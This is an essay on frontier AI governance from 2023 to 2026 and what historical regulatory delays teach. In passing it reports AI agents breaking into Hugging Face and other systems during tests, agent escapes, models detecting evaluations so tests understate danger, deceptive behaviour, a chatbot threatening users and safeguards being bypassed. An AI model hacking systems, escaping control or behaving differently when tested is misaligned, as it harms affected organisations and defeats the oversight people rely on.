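A government in this position has good reason to look for steps short of a ban that reduce one danger without greatly increasing the other. A short pause may also be reasonable if the benefits would still be available afterwards. That is more likely to be true of a new hair spray than of a vaccine, because people who die of the disease during the pause cannot be helped by the vaccine later.

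## Frontier AI, 2023 to 2026

Either restricting or not restricting frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, could lead to catastrophe. A model that finds flaws in software can help a hospital repair its network or help a criminal break into it. By December 2026 no AI catastrophe had occurred and most of the main decisions had not been made, so nobody could yet judge them in hindsight.

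### A warning that the makers signed

In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Many of them worried that a model might escape human control, carry out large cyberattacks or help someone build a biological weapon. That November, 28 countries and the European Union met at Bletchley Park in England and acknowledged that such models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

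The makers of frontier AI helped publicise the dangers of their products, whereas the makers of leaded petrol and CFCs had played theirs down. Evidence for the dangers of AI was still thin. Models were improving quickly, and researchers could describe how a much stronger one might do great damage, but no model had done such damage. Informed people disagreed widely about the probability of disaster.

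President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, more than any known model had used, and to share their safety test results. President Donald Trump revoked this evidence-generating measure in January 2025. The federal institute that tested models continued under a new name, but participation was voluntary for companies.

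### California's veto and the law that followed

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to follow a written safety plan, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down. The bill would also have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similarly severe damage.

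Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. But he argued that a model's size is a poor measure of its danger, so the bill might give the public a false sense of security while smaller, specialised models caused harm. He also objected that it applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model. He wrote that any rule had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported that he also announced that the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and other experts would study where the technology was heading.

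State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, replied in a California State Senate press release that leading AI researchers had helped him write it. He added that the veto left the companies under no binding restrictions, since their voluntary promises were unenforceable and Congress was paralysed.

This was one of the better deferrals. Newsom said what evidence he wanted and asked people to supply it, although he set no date for a decision. The experts reported in June 2025, and he signed a new law, SB 53, exactly a year after the veto. It applies to developers of models above the same 10²⁶ threshold, with the heaviest duties for those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Under it:

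- Large developers must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and must follow it.
- Developers must publish a report on each new frontier model when they release it.
- They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.
- They may not punish employees who report a serious danger.

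SB 53's threshold also sorts models by size, so the year of study did not resolve Newsom's main objection. The larger change was that the state demanded less. SB 53 makes companies disclose their precautions but does not let California block a release. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for the smallest of the large developers. The law is best understood as a way to gather evidence, which suits a risk that nobody can yet estimate well.

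New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and takes effect in 2027. Illinois legislators passed a frontier safety bill in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026).

### The federal campaign against state laws

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing laws on AI models for ten years, without replacing them with federal rules. The Senate removed the clause in July by 99 votes to 1. A later attempt to attach a similar ban to the annual defence bill also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Like the 1998 freeze on derivatives rules, the ten-year ban had an end date but required no decision by then.

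In December 2025, Trump turned to an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). It directed the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws the department judged "onerous". An executive order binds federal agencies but cannot repeal a state law, so SB 53 stayed in force. The Justice Department did join the developer xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026).

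Trump's stated reasons for the order were that 50 sets of rules are hard to comply with, that some states were forcing ideological bias into models, and that some were regulating beyond their borders. He also wrote that the United States was in a race with its adversaries. None of these reasons depends on a lack of evidence about catastrophic risk, so new evidence about that risk would not remove them. The order was therefore an attempt to stop state regulation rather than defer it.

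### Postponements in Europe

The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024 and takes effect in stages. An amendment, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI. The rules for stand-alone systems in areas such as hiring, credit, policing and critical infrastructure will now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review (2026). The rules for AI built into products such as medical devices will apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

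Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that the main reason for the delay was to give companies technical standards and guidance before they have to comply. This reason concerns how to carry out the rules, and it supports a fixed delay better than an open-ended one. The rules will take effect on the new dates unless legislators change the law again, though companies have now seen them do so once.

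The postponement mattered less for catastrophic risk than the headlines suggested, because since August 2025 the AI Act has separately required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The amendment withdrew nothing already in force, according to the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), and it banned two more practices.

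Britain has waited longer and has set no date for legislation. In July 2024 its new Labour government promised to legislate for the developers of the most powerful models, but it had not introduced a bill by December 2026. Meanwhile, its AI Security Institute became one of the main public bodies in the world testing frontier models, though no evidence it found would oblige the government to legislate.

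### The case for restraint

Some opponents of new rules, such as Newsom, did not deny the danger but feared that legislators would regulate the wrong things. In September 2026 House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that technical progress had "rendered obsolete" the recommendations a House task force had made less than two years earlier (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). If Congress had enacted them immediately, companies might now be spending money on outdated precautions.

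Compliance also costs a small company proportionately more. *Incumbent Advantage*, published by the newsletter AI Central, argues that the leading developers already have safety teams and outside evaluators, so rules modelled on their practices would mostly burden their competitors. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has described the developers' safety campaign in similar terms. On this view, developers' warnings about their own products are weaker evidence of danger than they seem.

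Another fear is that the United States will fall behind China. Erin Houchin, a Republican who backed a federal AI bill, said that a patchwork of state laws could have that effect, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. A lost lead could be hard to regain, so regulation might itself do irreversible harm.

Holding back a model can also leave people less safe, because defenders can use it to find and repair flaws before attackers exploit them. Hospitals, small banks and local utilities have few other ways to keep up with attackers. Prosecutors can already charge anyone who uses AI to break into a computer. Trump added that the models are so complex that outsiders would struggle to inspect them.

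These arguments are serious, but they support different policies. The problem of 50 sets of rules supports a single national standard, which Trump's order called for. If rules become outdated quickly, legislators can require frequent reviews, as the Montreal Protocol does. They can also exempt small companies, as SB 53 largely does. The fear of losing to China could justify having no burdensome rules, but it is a weaker argument against requiring companies to report incidents, which barely slows them down.

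Criminal law is also poorly suited to some of the dangers. In 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had used the agents as a tool for breaking in, so it was unclear whom the law should hold responsible. Duball describes a California class action in which the plaintiffs argue that the agents' autonomy is no defence for OpenAI.

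### Mythos and the June order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) calls the model's cyber capabilities unprecedented. The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) later warned that advanced models could find unknown flaws in software, write working attacks and carry out complex operations with little human help. According to Bullock, the White House had dismissed national security concerns about AI for months before it changed course. In May the Commerce Department agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Officials changed their minds because of what a model could do, before any disaster occurred, which is unusual among the cases of delay.

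The administration changed course hesitantly. On 21 May Trump called off the signing of an order on testing, saying he did not want to endanger America's lead. He signed a revised version on 2 June. It invited developers to give the government up to 30 days with a powerful new model before sharing it with other trusted partners. The May draft had allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), makes the scheme voluntary and states that it does not authorise any compulsory licence. Tech Policy Press recalled that some officials had earlier compared their plans to an "FDA for AI", but the order does not require approval before release, as the FDA does for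 medicines.

Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic not to give any foreign national access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models without a licence, even inside the United States or on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign nationals from Americans, so it switched both models off for everyone. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) stresses that the department had not ordered a general shutdown.

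The department relied on its power to control exports. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) found that the department was making two new claims: that a model is itself a controlled technology, and that letting a foreigner use it over the internet counts as an export. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had advised that letting foreigners use cloud software over the internet was not an export. A customer with staff in Canada sued, arguing that the order exceeded the government's powers.

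On 26 June the department let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the restrictions. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate on rules for future models. Lutnick reserved the right to restrict the models again.

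### Safety measure or political pressure?

The government had a plausible safety reason. Another American company had reportedly told officials that researchers could bypass the models' safeguards and use their full hacking abilities. Mayer Brown thought the public record gave the department some basis for fearing misuse by foreign military intelligence. The government also asked OpenAI that month to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, so its concern extended beyond Anthropic.

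Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) pointed out that the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, which raised suspicion that the order had another motive. Anthropic said that the weaknesses were minor and that other companies' models shared them. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), it also said that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The order's reach is also hard to explain, because one of the regulations it cited deals with military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, but the ban covered every foreigner in the world.

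The request to OpenAI makes it unlikely that hostility to Anthropic was the only motive, although the government ordered Anthropic and only asked OpenAI. Officials may have had both motives, but they did not publish the letter or the evidence behind it, so outsiders cannot tell how much each mattered.

That secrecy is the main objection to regulating in this way. Other developers could not learn from the order to Anthropic which abilities would bring a restriction or what would lift it. When the EPA limited lead in petrol, by contrast, it had to publish its evidence and defend it in court. Informal regulation had drawn criticism before the Commerce Department acted. Kevin Frazier and Alan Rozenshtein titled their analysis of the 2 June executive order and its background "AI Governance by Phone Call" (Pompilio, 2026, *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*). Just Security argued that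 the Commerce Department may have no alternative to private, one-off orders unless the government accepts broader safety rules.

An order of this kind has the advantage of speed. The American rules on spray cans took about 18 months to write, and a dangerous model could spread around the world in far less time. An emergency power is easier to defend if a public rule replaces it, and Mayer Brown noted that the department could still publish technical thresholds later.

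The White House finished the voluntary testing scheme by its August deadline but would not say what it contained, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Forlini (2026) reported that only companies invited to take part would see the details, and *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) described complaints from smaller developers. The government has good reason to hide its tests of hacking ability, since attackers could learn from them, but less reason to hide the procedure that a company has to follow.

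### The accord of 29 September

By September, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all disclosed that their models had reached computer systems they were not supposed to enter during tests. Anthropic alone reported four cases, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. On 29 September Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a short accord at the White House. The companies agreed to four layers of protection:

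1. Internal controls watch what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release.
2. A separate team inside the company checks that the controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor checks them too.
4. A committee of independent board members receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The accord has no deadlines or penalties and does not name auditors. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reported that the companies were already doing some of this. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought the accord balanced regulation against room to innovate, including room to make models safer. Robin Jia, a computer scientist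 at the same university, doubted that self-policing deserved so much faith, because hacking incidents will have greater consequences as models improve.

The accord covers most of the leading American developers, unlike the voluntary agreement on derivatives in the 1990s, which left out insurers such as AIG. But the consequences for a company that ignores it are just as weak. Its most useful sentence may be the signatories' acceptance that it might make sense to turn these steps into law.

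### The FRONTIER Act

In July 2026 the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the House of Representatives. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. Developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years and earned more than $50 million would have to publish a safety plan and hire an auditor each year to check that they follow it.

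A company can faithfully follow a bad plan, so the bill adds a second check for the largest developers, with at least $10 billion in AI spending and more than $5 billion in revenue. Organisations licensed by the government would judge whether these developers' precautions are adequate. Precautions would count as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

That test requires probabilities that nobody knows. Suppose a model would bring $50 billion in benefits but might cause a $1 trillion catastrophe. It passes if the chance of catastrophe is below 5 percent, so an assessor who estimates 1 percent would approve the precautions and one who estimates 10 percent would not. The bill also lets officials raise the computing threshold but not lower it. If better methods let developers build dangerous models with less computing, the law might not cover them, as Newsom feared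 in 2024.

Most of the opposition concerned limits on state laws. An earlier draft would have imposed a three-year ban on state laws about how companies build models. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* welcomed the bill's narrower limits but still objected to them, and to the lack of a way for whistleblowers to report violations. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a vote in December.

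The elections of 3 November changed those plans. Democrats won majorities in both houses, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte. The new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. It would also require companies to disclose when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement, and to submit that work to audits.

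In an exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. The question combined two issues, and many people who oppose a data centre near their home may have no view on catastrophic risk. If every member votes, the Democrats will also need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most Senate bills need to overcome a filibuster. Trump has promised never to "stifle" the technology, and overriding a veto would take about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

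On 30 November, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In a statement from the Prime Minister's Office, he said he would use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks. Business Quarter reported that he wanted international principles before a British law. An agreement would address the fear of acting alone, but the Trump administration has resisted international rules. If Britain waits for an agreement before it legislates, the length of the delay will depend on other governments.

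### What binds, and whether action is belated

| Measure | Whom it binds | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Takes effect in 2027 |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Their developers | In force since August 2025 |
| EU rules for high-risk uses | Makers and users of those systems | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
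| US testing scheme | Nobody (voluntary) | Agreed with leading companies in August 2026 |
| Commerce Department order | Anthropic | Withdrawn on 30 June 2026 |
| White House accord | Nobody (voluntary) | Signed on 29 September 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Large developers, if passed | Under revision |
| Manchester Compact | Nobody yet | Proposed on 30 November 2026 |

California passed SB 53 before any known harm on the scale the law addresses, so it was not belated action. The term does not fit the Commerce Department's June order well either, since officials were responding to a reported weakness in a model's safeguards. Congress has passed no binding safety rules for frontier models, so the term cannot yet apply to federal legislation.

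AI agents have already broken into other organisations' computers. A federal law passed in 2027 would come too late for the people affected, but it could still come before the much larger harms that the signatories feared in 2023. However, no federal measure now in force specifies a finding about a model that would oblige the government to act before such a harm occurs.

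## What the cases can and cannot teach about frontier technologies

People who want binding rules on AI soon often argue from the history of delayed regulation. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that industry used calls for more evidence to delay necessary rules on tobacco, acid rain, ozone depletion and climate change. They quote three passages urging caution about regulation and ask the reader to guess the subject of each. The passages come from a doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress on tobacco, a 1990 paper on climate change, and a 2024 letter opposing California's AI bill SB 1047.

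Laid out in full, the argument from history has four steps:

1. Past deferrals did great harm.
2. They did so because governments demanded proof before acting.
3. AI resembles those cases.
4. Governments should therefore regulate AI on weaker evidence than they have usually required.

### The debate over evidence-based AI policy

Casper and his co-authors were responding to a varied group of people who want AI policy to be "evidence-based". Governor Gavin Newsom had asked for rules grounded in empirical evidence when he vetoed SB 1047. The investor Martin Casado wanted no new kinds of regulation until researchers understood AI's marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds beyond that of existing computer systems. Seventeen researchers, including Rishi Bommasani, wrote in 2024 that policies that commit a government heavily should require strong evidence.

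Casper and colleagues reply that the evidence available to governments is skewed. Companies choose what to disclose, subtle harms are harder to measure than obvious ones, and there is no data on harms that have never happened. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users in 2023, for example, the company patched it but never published a report on what went wrong. They also point out that five of the 17 researchers had ties to technology companies that their article did not list.

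The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the latest in a series of expert reports commissioned by governments that met at Bletchley Park in 2023, describes an "evidence dilemma". If governments act early on limited evidence, their measures may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but if they wait for stronger evidence, a sudden leap in AI's abilities could leave society unprepared or make it impossible to reduce the risk. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Newsom requested after his veto, quotes the previous edition's version of the dilemma. According to the law firm Wiggin, the 2026 edition treats it as plausible that AI progress will stall before 2030, continue at its current rate or speed up dramatically.

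The dilemma is less severe if governments can choose among measures that need different amounts of evidence. Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. Banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation, for example, while requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. They accept that a lack of evidence can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing evidence.

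A measure is worth its cost if the chance that it averts a loss exceeds the cost divided by the loss. If the loss is $1 trillion, a ban that costs $100 billion needs a chance of success above 10 percent, while a reporting rule that costs $100 million needs one above only 1 in 10,000. Informed people can easily disagree about whether a ban on AI would meet the first threshold, but few would be confident that a reporting rule would miss the second. However, a reporting rule averts nothing unless somebody acts on the reports.

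Bommasani and colleagues are on the other side of the debate but reach a similar position. They recommend public disclosure, outside testing and a system for reporting harm, and they count forecasts and simulations as evidence along with harms that have already occurred. They write that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great damage. Much of the remaining disagreement is therefore about restrictions. Governments had room to adopt more of the measures that both groups support. Casper and colleagues listed 15 such measures and found that in February 2025 the European Union had fully enacted nine. Britain and the United States each had only one, a government institute that studied AI.

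### Testing the argument against the record

Delay did great harm with leaded petrol and at Fukushima, but people tend to cite such cases because they ended badly. The two-year delay in regulating spray cans did very little damage to the ozone layer. Scientists with nothing to gain also disagreed about important parts of the acid rain and ozone cases, so industry denial was only part of the story.

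It is harder to show that a demand for proof caused the harm. Such demands played a part in the lawsuit against the American lead rule and in the EPA's refusal to regulate greenhouse gases in 2003. But research on leaded petrol lapsed after 1926 mainly because no one had a duty to do it. Japan's nuclear regulator did not see the most important tsunami estimate until four days before the Fukushima disaster. Governments had proof of tobacco's harms for decades and still held back from regulating it.

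A lower standard of proof would have changed little in those cases. With leaded petrol and Fukushima, no one had a duty to produce the evidence, and the government had no deadline for deciding. The record therefore supports the process rules that Casper and colleagues propose more strongly than it supports lowering the standard of proof in general.

### Objections from the other side

Critics of early regulation can choose different analogies. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) acknowledge the argument that excessive regulation of nuclear power led to hundreds of thousands of early deaths from air pollution that more reactors would have prevented. They also cite a 1992 American law on home taping that the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost as soon as Congress passed it. Bommasani and colleagues caution that their comparisons with oil and tobacco are not meant to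 suggest that AI companies share those industries' motives. They also note that a government can enforce rules on seat belts within its borders much more easily than rules on software.

Early restrictions also delay benefits. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) gives the example of self-driving cars, which it describes as safer than human drivers but which people still resist. This objection is stronger for AI than it was for spray cans, because spray cans had cheap substitutes, while there is no equally good substitute for a model that helps scientists find new medicines.

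Rules may also protect large companies from smaller competitors. This is a serious problem with licences, which can keep a newcomer out of the market, but a minor one with reports that only the largest developers have to file. Winter and Bullock estimate that a reporting rule the Biden administration proposed would have required about five companies to send one email every few months.

Kapoor and colleagues also question how quickly AI will change society. They consider it a transformative technology, but argue that people and organisations set the pace of its effects. AI may speed up drug discovery, for instance, but clinical trials still take years. If they are right, governments will have more time to observe many harms than the models' rapid improvement suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that drastic measures against superintelligence would make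 matters much worse if AI turned out to resemble earlier technologies. They would rather reduce uncertainty and make society more resilient.

The argument that AI will take effect slowly is convincing for medicine and employment, where many organisations have to change before AI can have its full effect. It is weaker for cyberattacks, because slow institutions make them more dangerous. An attacker can adopt a new tool in a day, but a hospital may need months to repair its software. Resilience would help against cyberattacks whether AI brings change quickly or slowly.

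### How AI differs from the earlier cases

Vermeer (2024), in the RAND study *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. None of the four offers a complete model for governing AI, but Vermeer found that governments have more success when they can monitor something physical. Inspectors can track the materials that nuclear weapons require, and only ten countries have ever acquired the weapons, although President Kennedy predicted that 15 to 25 might have them by the 1970s. American export controls on encryption failed, partly because people could copy the software. People can also copy a finished AI model, which is a file, but training one takes many specialised chips.

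AI also changes much faster than the hazards in the earlier cases. Lead and CFCs built up over decades. In 2025 Bommasani and colleagues reported that the computing power used to train leading models was growing about fourfold each year. At that rate, it would grow sixteenfold in the two years a law might take to pass.

This speed is a reason both to prepare early and to keep the rules flexible. The $100 million cost threshold in SB 1047 would have quickly become outdated. Less than four months after the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model. The final training run of the model it was built on had apparently cost under $6 million.

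Companies hold much of the evidence about AI, as they did with tobacco and the tsunami estimate. Scientists could measure ozone over Antarctica without DuPont's cooperation, but they cannot test a model that its developer uses only internally. Rules requiring early disclosure are therefore more important for AI than they were for CFCs. But AI developers have been more open about danger than cigarette companies were. In 2025, OpenAI and Google reported that their models were approaching risk thresholds the companies had set for themselves.

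International rivalry weakens the case for one country to restrict AI by itself. Several governments expect AI to give them a military advantage, which none expected of the CFCs in hair spray. But Vermeer suggests that competition between countries might be the greatest source of danger from AI, which is a reason to seek international agreements early.

Whether a mistake with AI is reversible depends on how the developer releases the model. Anthropic was able to switch off two of its models for all customers in June 2026. But if people can download a model, the developer cannot recall it, just as DuPont could not recall a gas from the atmosphere. The case for acting before release is therefore much stronger for downloadable models. Regulators can also reverse some of their own decisions, for example by letting a delayed release go ahead, though the company may not regain customers it lost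 during the delay.

The last difference is whether governments could learn from a first disaster. Japan could study the Fukushima accident and write better rules. According to LawAI (2026), developers disclosed escapes of AI agents in 2026, which the UK's AI Security Institute also reported. These smaller incidents offer the same opportunity, and if such incidents worsen gradually, governments can learn from each one.

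Regulators who wait for a serious failure before acting will be too late if one of the first is a catastrophe. A period without disaster is little evidence of whether early failures will be small or catastrophic. The space shuttle *Challenger* completed nine flights before it broke apart in 1986, and Casper and colleagues note that those successes made engineers less attentive to warnings. Early action is therefore easier to justify against rare, extreme dangers than against common ones that can be detected while the damage is still small.

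### Three cases from biology

Biology offers a test of the argument outside AI, because governments and scientists have restricted some biological research without proof that it would cause a disaster.

In October 2014, after safety lapses at federal laboratories, the White House paused new funding for certain experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It asked an advisory board to recommend a policy, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) commissioned a study of the risks and benefits. The pause stopped 21 projects, but the NIH later exempted ten of them. The pause ended in December 2017, when the government introduced a special review for individual proposals.

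Officials used this pause better than most governments used their deferrals, because they restricted the activity while they looked for evidence, and they paid for a study. But the study, at more than 1,000 pages, could not establish how likely a laboratory accident was, partly because there were few good data on human error. The government might have learned more by requiring laboratories nationwide to report accidents. Under the new system, reviewers examined only a handful of projects over the next several years. That could mean that few projects were dangerous or that the definition was too narrow.

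The Biden administration issued a broader policy in May 2024, to take effect a year later. On 5 May 2025, one day before that date, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 120 days. He also ordered them to suspend federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until the new policy was ready. The deadline passed in September 2025 without one. Here a missed deadline left a restriction in place, whereas in most of the historical cases delay let the hazard continue. That is safer for the public if the research is dangerous, but scientists whose work is harmless can wait indefinitely for an answer.

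The third case is mirror bacteria, which do not yet exist and whose molecules would be mirror images of those in all known life. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had hoped to create mirror life themselves, warned in *Science* against making such bacteria. They feared that the immune systems of people, animals and plants might not recognise the bacteria, and that natural predators might not control them. The group thought mirror life was at least a decade away, and asked researchers not to try to create it and funders not to pay for it unless compelling evidence showed that it would be safe.

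The case for restraint is strong for mirror bacteria because little would be lost and nobody could reliably recall a self-reproducing organism after it had spread. No company sells mirror bacteria, and researchers can continue related work on mirror-image molecules for medicines. Advanced AI is harder to restrict in the same way because many people already use it, and the same model may be useful in one setting and dangerous in another.

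Voluntary restraint can also fail. Vermeer contrasts the recombinant DNA pause of 1974, which researchers observed, with the effort to prevent people from creating genetically edited babies. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of the first such babies, in violation of Chinese regulations, and later received a three-year prison sentence. Other researchers knew about the project but did not stop it.

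### Deadlines

The spray-can case, in which American agencies decided on time, best supports the use of deadlines. A deadline can fail if missing it has no consequences, as TEPCO's delayed safety report and the 2025 order on pathogen research show. Legislators can also postpone a deadline, as the European Union did with its rules for high-risk AI.

A deadline works better when the rules state in advance what will happen if it is missed, as Japan's reactor rules have done since 2013. An AI law could make a temporary safety standard take effect automatically unless the regulator adopted a different one by a given date. The country would have to be able to tolerate the temporary standard for years, because a divided legislature might never replace it.

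### If-then triggers

An if-then commitment sets out in advance which safeguards must be in place if a model has a certain dangerous ability. Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) explains the idea and describes commitments that include delaying a model's release if necessary.

People who disagree about whether an AI model will ever be able to replace an expert adviser on biological weapons can still agree on what should happen if one can. In an example from Transformer, a publication about AI, the developer of such a model would have to make sure that even a determined user could not get this advice from it, and that terrorists were very unlikely to steal it.

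None of the historical deferrals had a full trigger of this kind. The closest was the British unit that looked for human cases of mad cow disease, but the government had not committed to a particular response if the unit found any.

The first difficulty is knowing when a model has met the trigger. In 2025 Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them, a sensible response to an inconclusive test. But Bommasani and colleagues report that models can often detect when they are being evaluated, so a test may understate the danger. Companies may also ignore their promises when a competitor is ahead. A legal trigger would be harder to ignore, but Transformer warns that if legislators begin work only after a model has met it, the law could come two years too late.

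People may also get used to a danger they would once have considered unacceptable. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, argues that AI has already met or nearly met conditions that people in 2020 would have thought justified a pause, such as apparently deceptive behaviour. The argument is open to hindsight bias because the author chose the conditions after the events, but it does show why developers and governments should write down such conditions in advance.

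A trigger also cannot cover a danger that nobody has imagined. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025) describes the "Lucretius problem", the tendency to infer future risks only from past experience. It proposes that one group invent detailed catastrophe scenarios and a separate group of insurance experts estimate their likelihood and cost. The US government already requires insurers to estimate their losses from hypothetical terrorist attacks. Such exercises would not reveal every danger, but they could add some triggers that a list based on past accidents would leave out.

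*Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024) recommends that developers introduce imperfect safeguards early and improve them repeatedly, much as they do with their products. The Montreal Protocol's regular reviews worked similarly.

### Duties to report and test

Fukushima and AIG most clearly support mandatory reporting, since prompt reports might have alerted regulators to both dangers in time. For AI, Casper and colleagues propose requiring developers to register their most advanced models, commission outside risk assessments and report serious incidents. Bommasani and colleagues also propose protecting employees who report dangers and independent researchers who test models in good faith.

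Without such duties, companies have a reason not to record dangers. Casper and colleagues quote legal guidance warning that an engineer's email about a design flaw may later help someone sue the company. They propose making the records compulsory and letting courts compare one developer's precautions with those of its competitors. Voluntary disclosure has left large gaps. In a 2024 index cited by Bommasani and colleagues, major developers scored an average of 31 percent for openness about how they reduce risks.

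Developers may still produce long reports that say little of substance, and regulators may not act on the risks that reports do reveal, just as Japan's nuclear regulator did not act on the weaknesses it knew about at Fukushima Daiichi. Governments may also treat disclosure as protection in itself. American cigarette packets carried a health warning from 1966, but smoking continued to kill large numbers of people for decades.

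### Expiry clauses

A government can set either a restriction or a permission to expire unless it is renewed. Britain's controls on beef and the American warning label on saccharin both lasted longer than the evidence justified, which supports putting expiry dates on restrictions. The case of leaded petrol supports putting them on permissions too, because the seller lost nothing when the research lapsed.

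The government has to decide carefully whether the restriction or the permission should expire. If a restriction lapses unless officials prove that a product is dangerous, its maker can gain by withholding evidence and waiting. A small company may not be able to afford the research if its permission lapses unless it shows that the product is safe. Renewal can also become a formality. American pesticide regulation offers a partial model, because officials re-evaluate approved products and can grant conditional approvals in the meantime.

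### Building state capacity early

Winter and Bullock argue that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now while building the ability to regulate competently later. They call this radical optionality because it keeps as many choices open as possible. Governments would hire experts, test models, collect reports, protect whistleblowers and help companies guard their models against theft. This work takes years, so a government that starts after the danger becomes obvious will probably be too late.

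The record of AIG's federal supervisor shows what can happen when a regulator lacks expertise. The national inventory of emissions that Congress used in its acid rain law is a more positive example. Winter and Bullock report that Britain's AI testing institute has received about ten times as much funding as its American counterpart, and they consider even the British amount far too little.

They argue that governments should spend an almost unlimited amount on such preparations, because the stakes are so high that even a measure with a 95 percent chance of being useless can be worth funding. That reasoning supports a large budget, but a government cannot use it to choose among projects, and there are not enough qualified people for all of them.

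Winter and Bullock acknowledge that officials may use new powers unwisely or against political opponents, and they cite the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as an apparent abuse. They therefore do not recommend broadly expanding emergency powers. Testing and reporting give officials less opportunity for abuse, though courts and legislators still need to supervise them.

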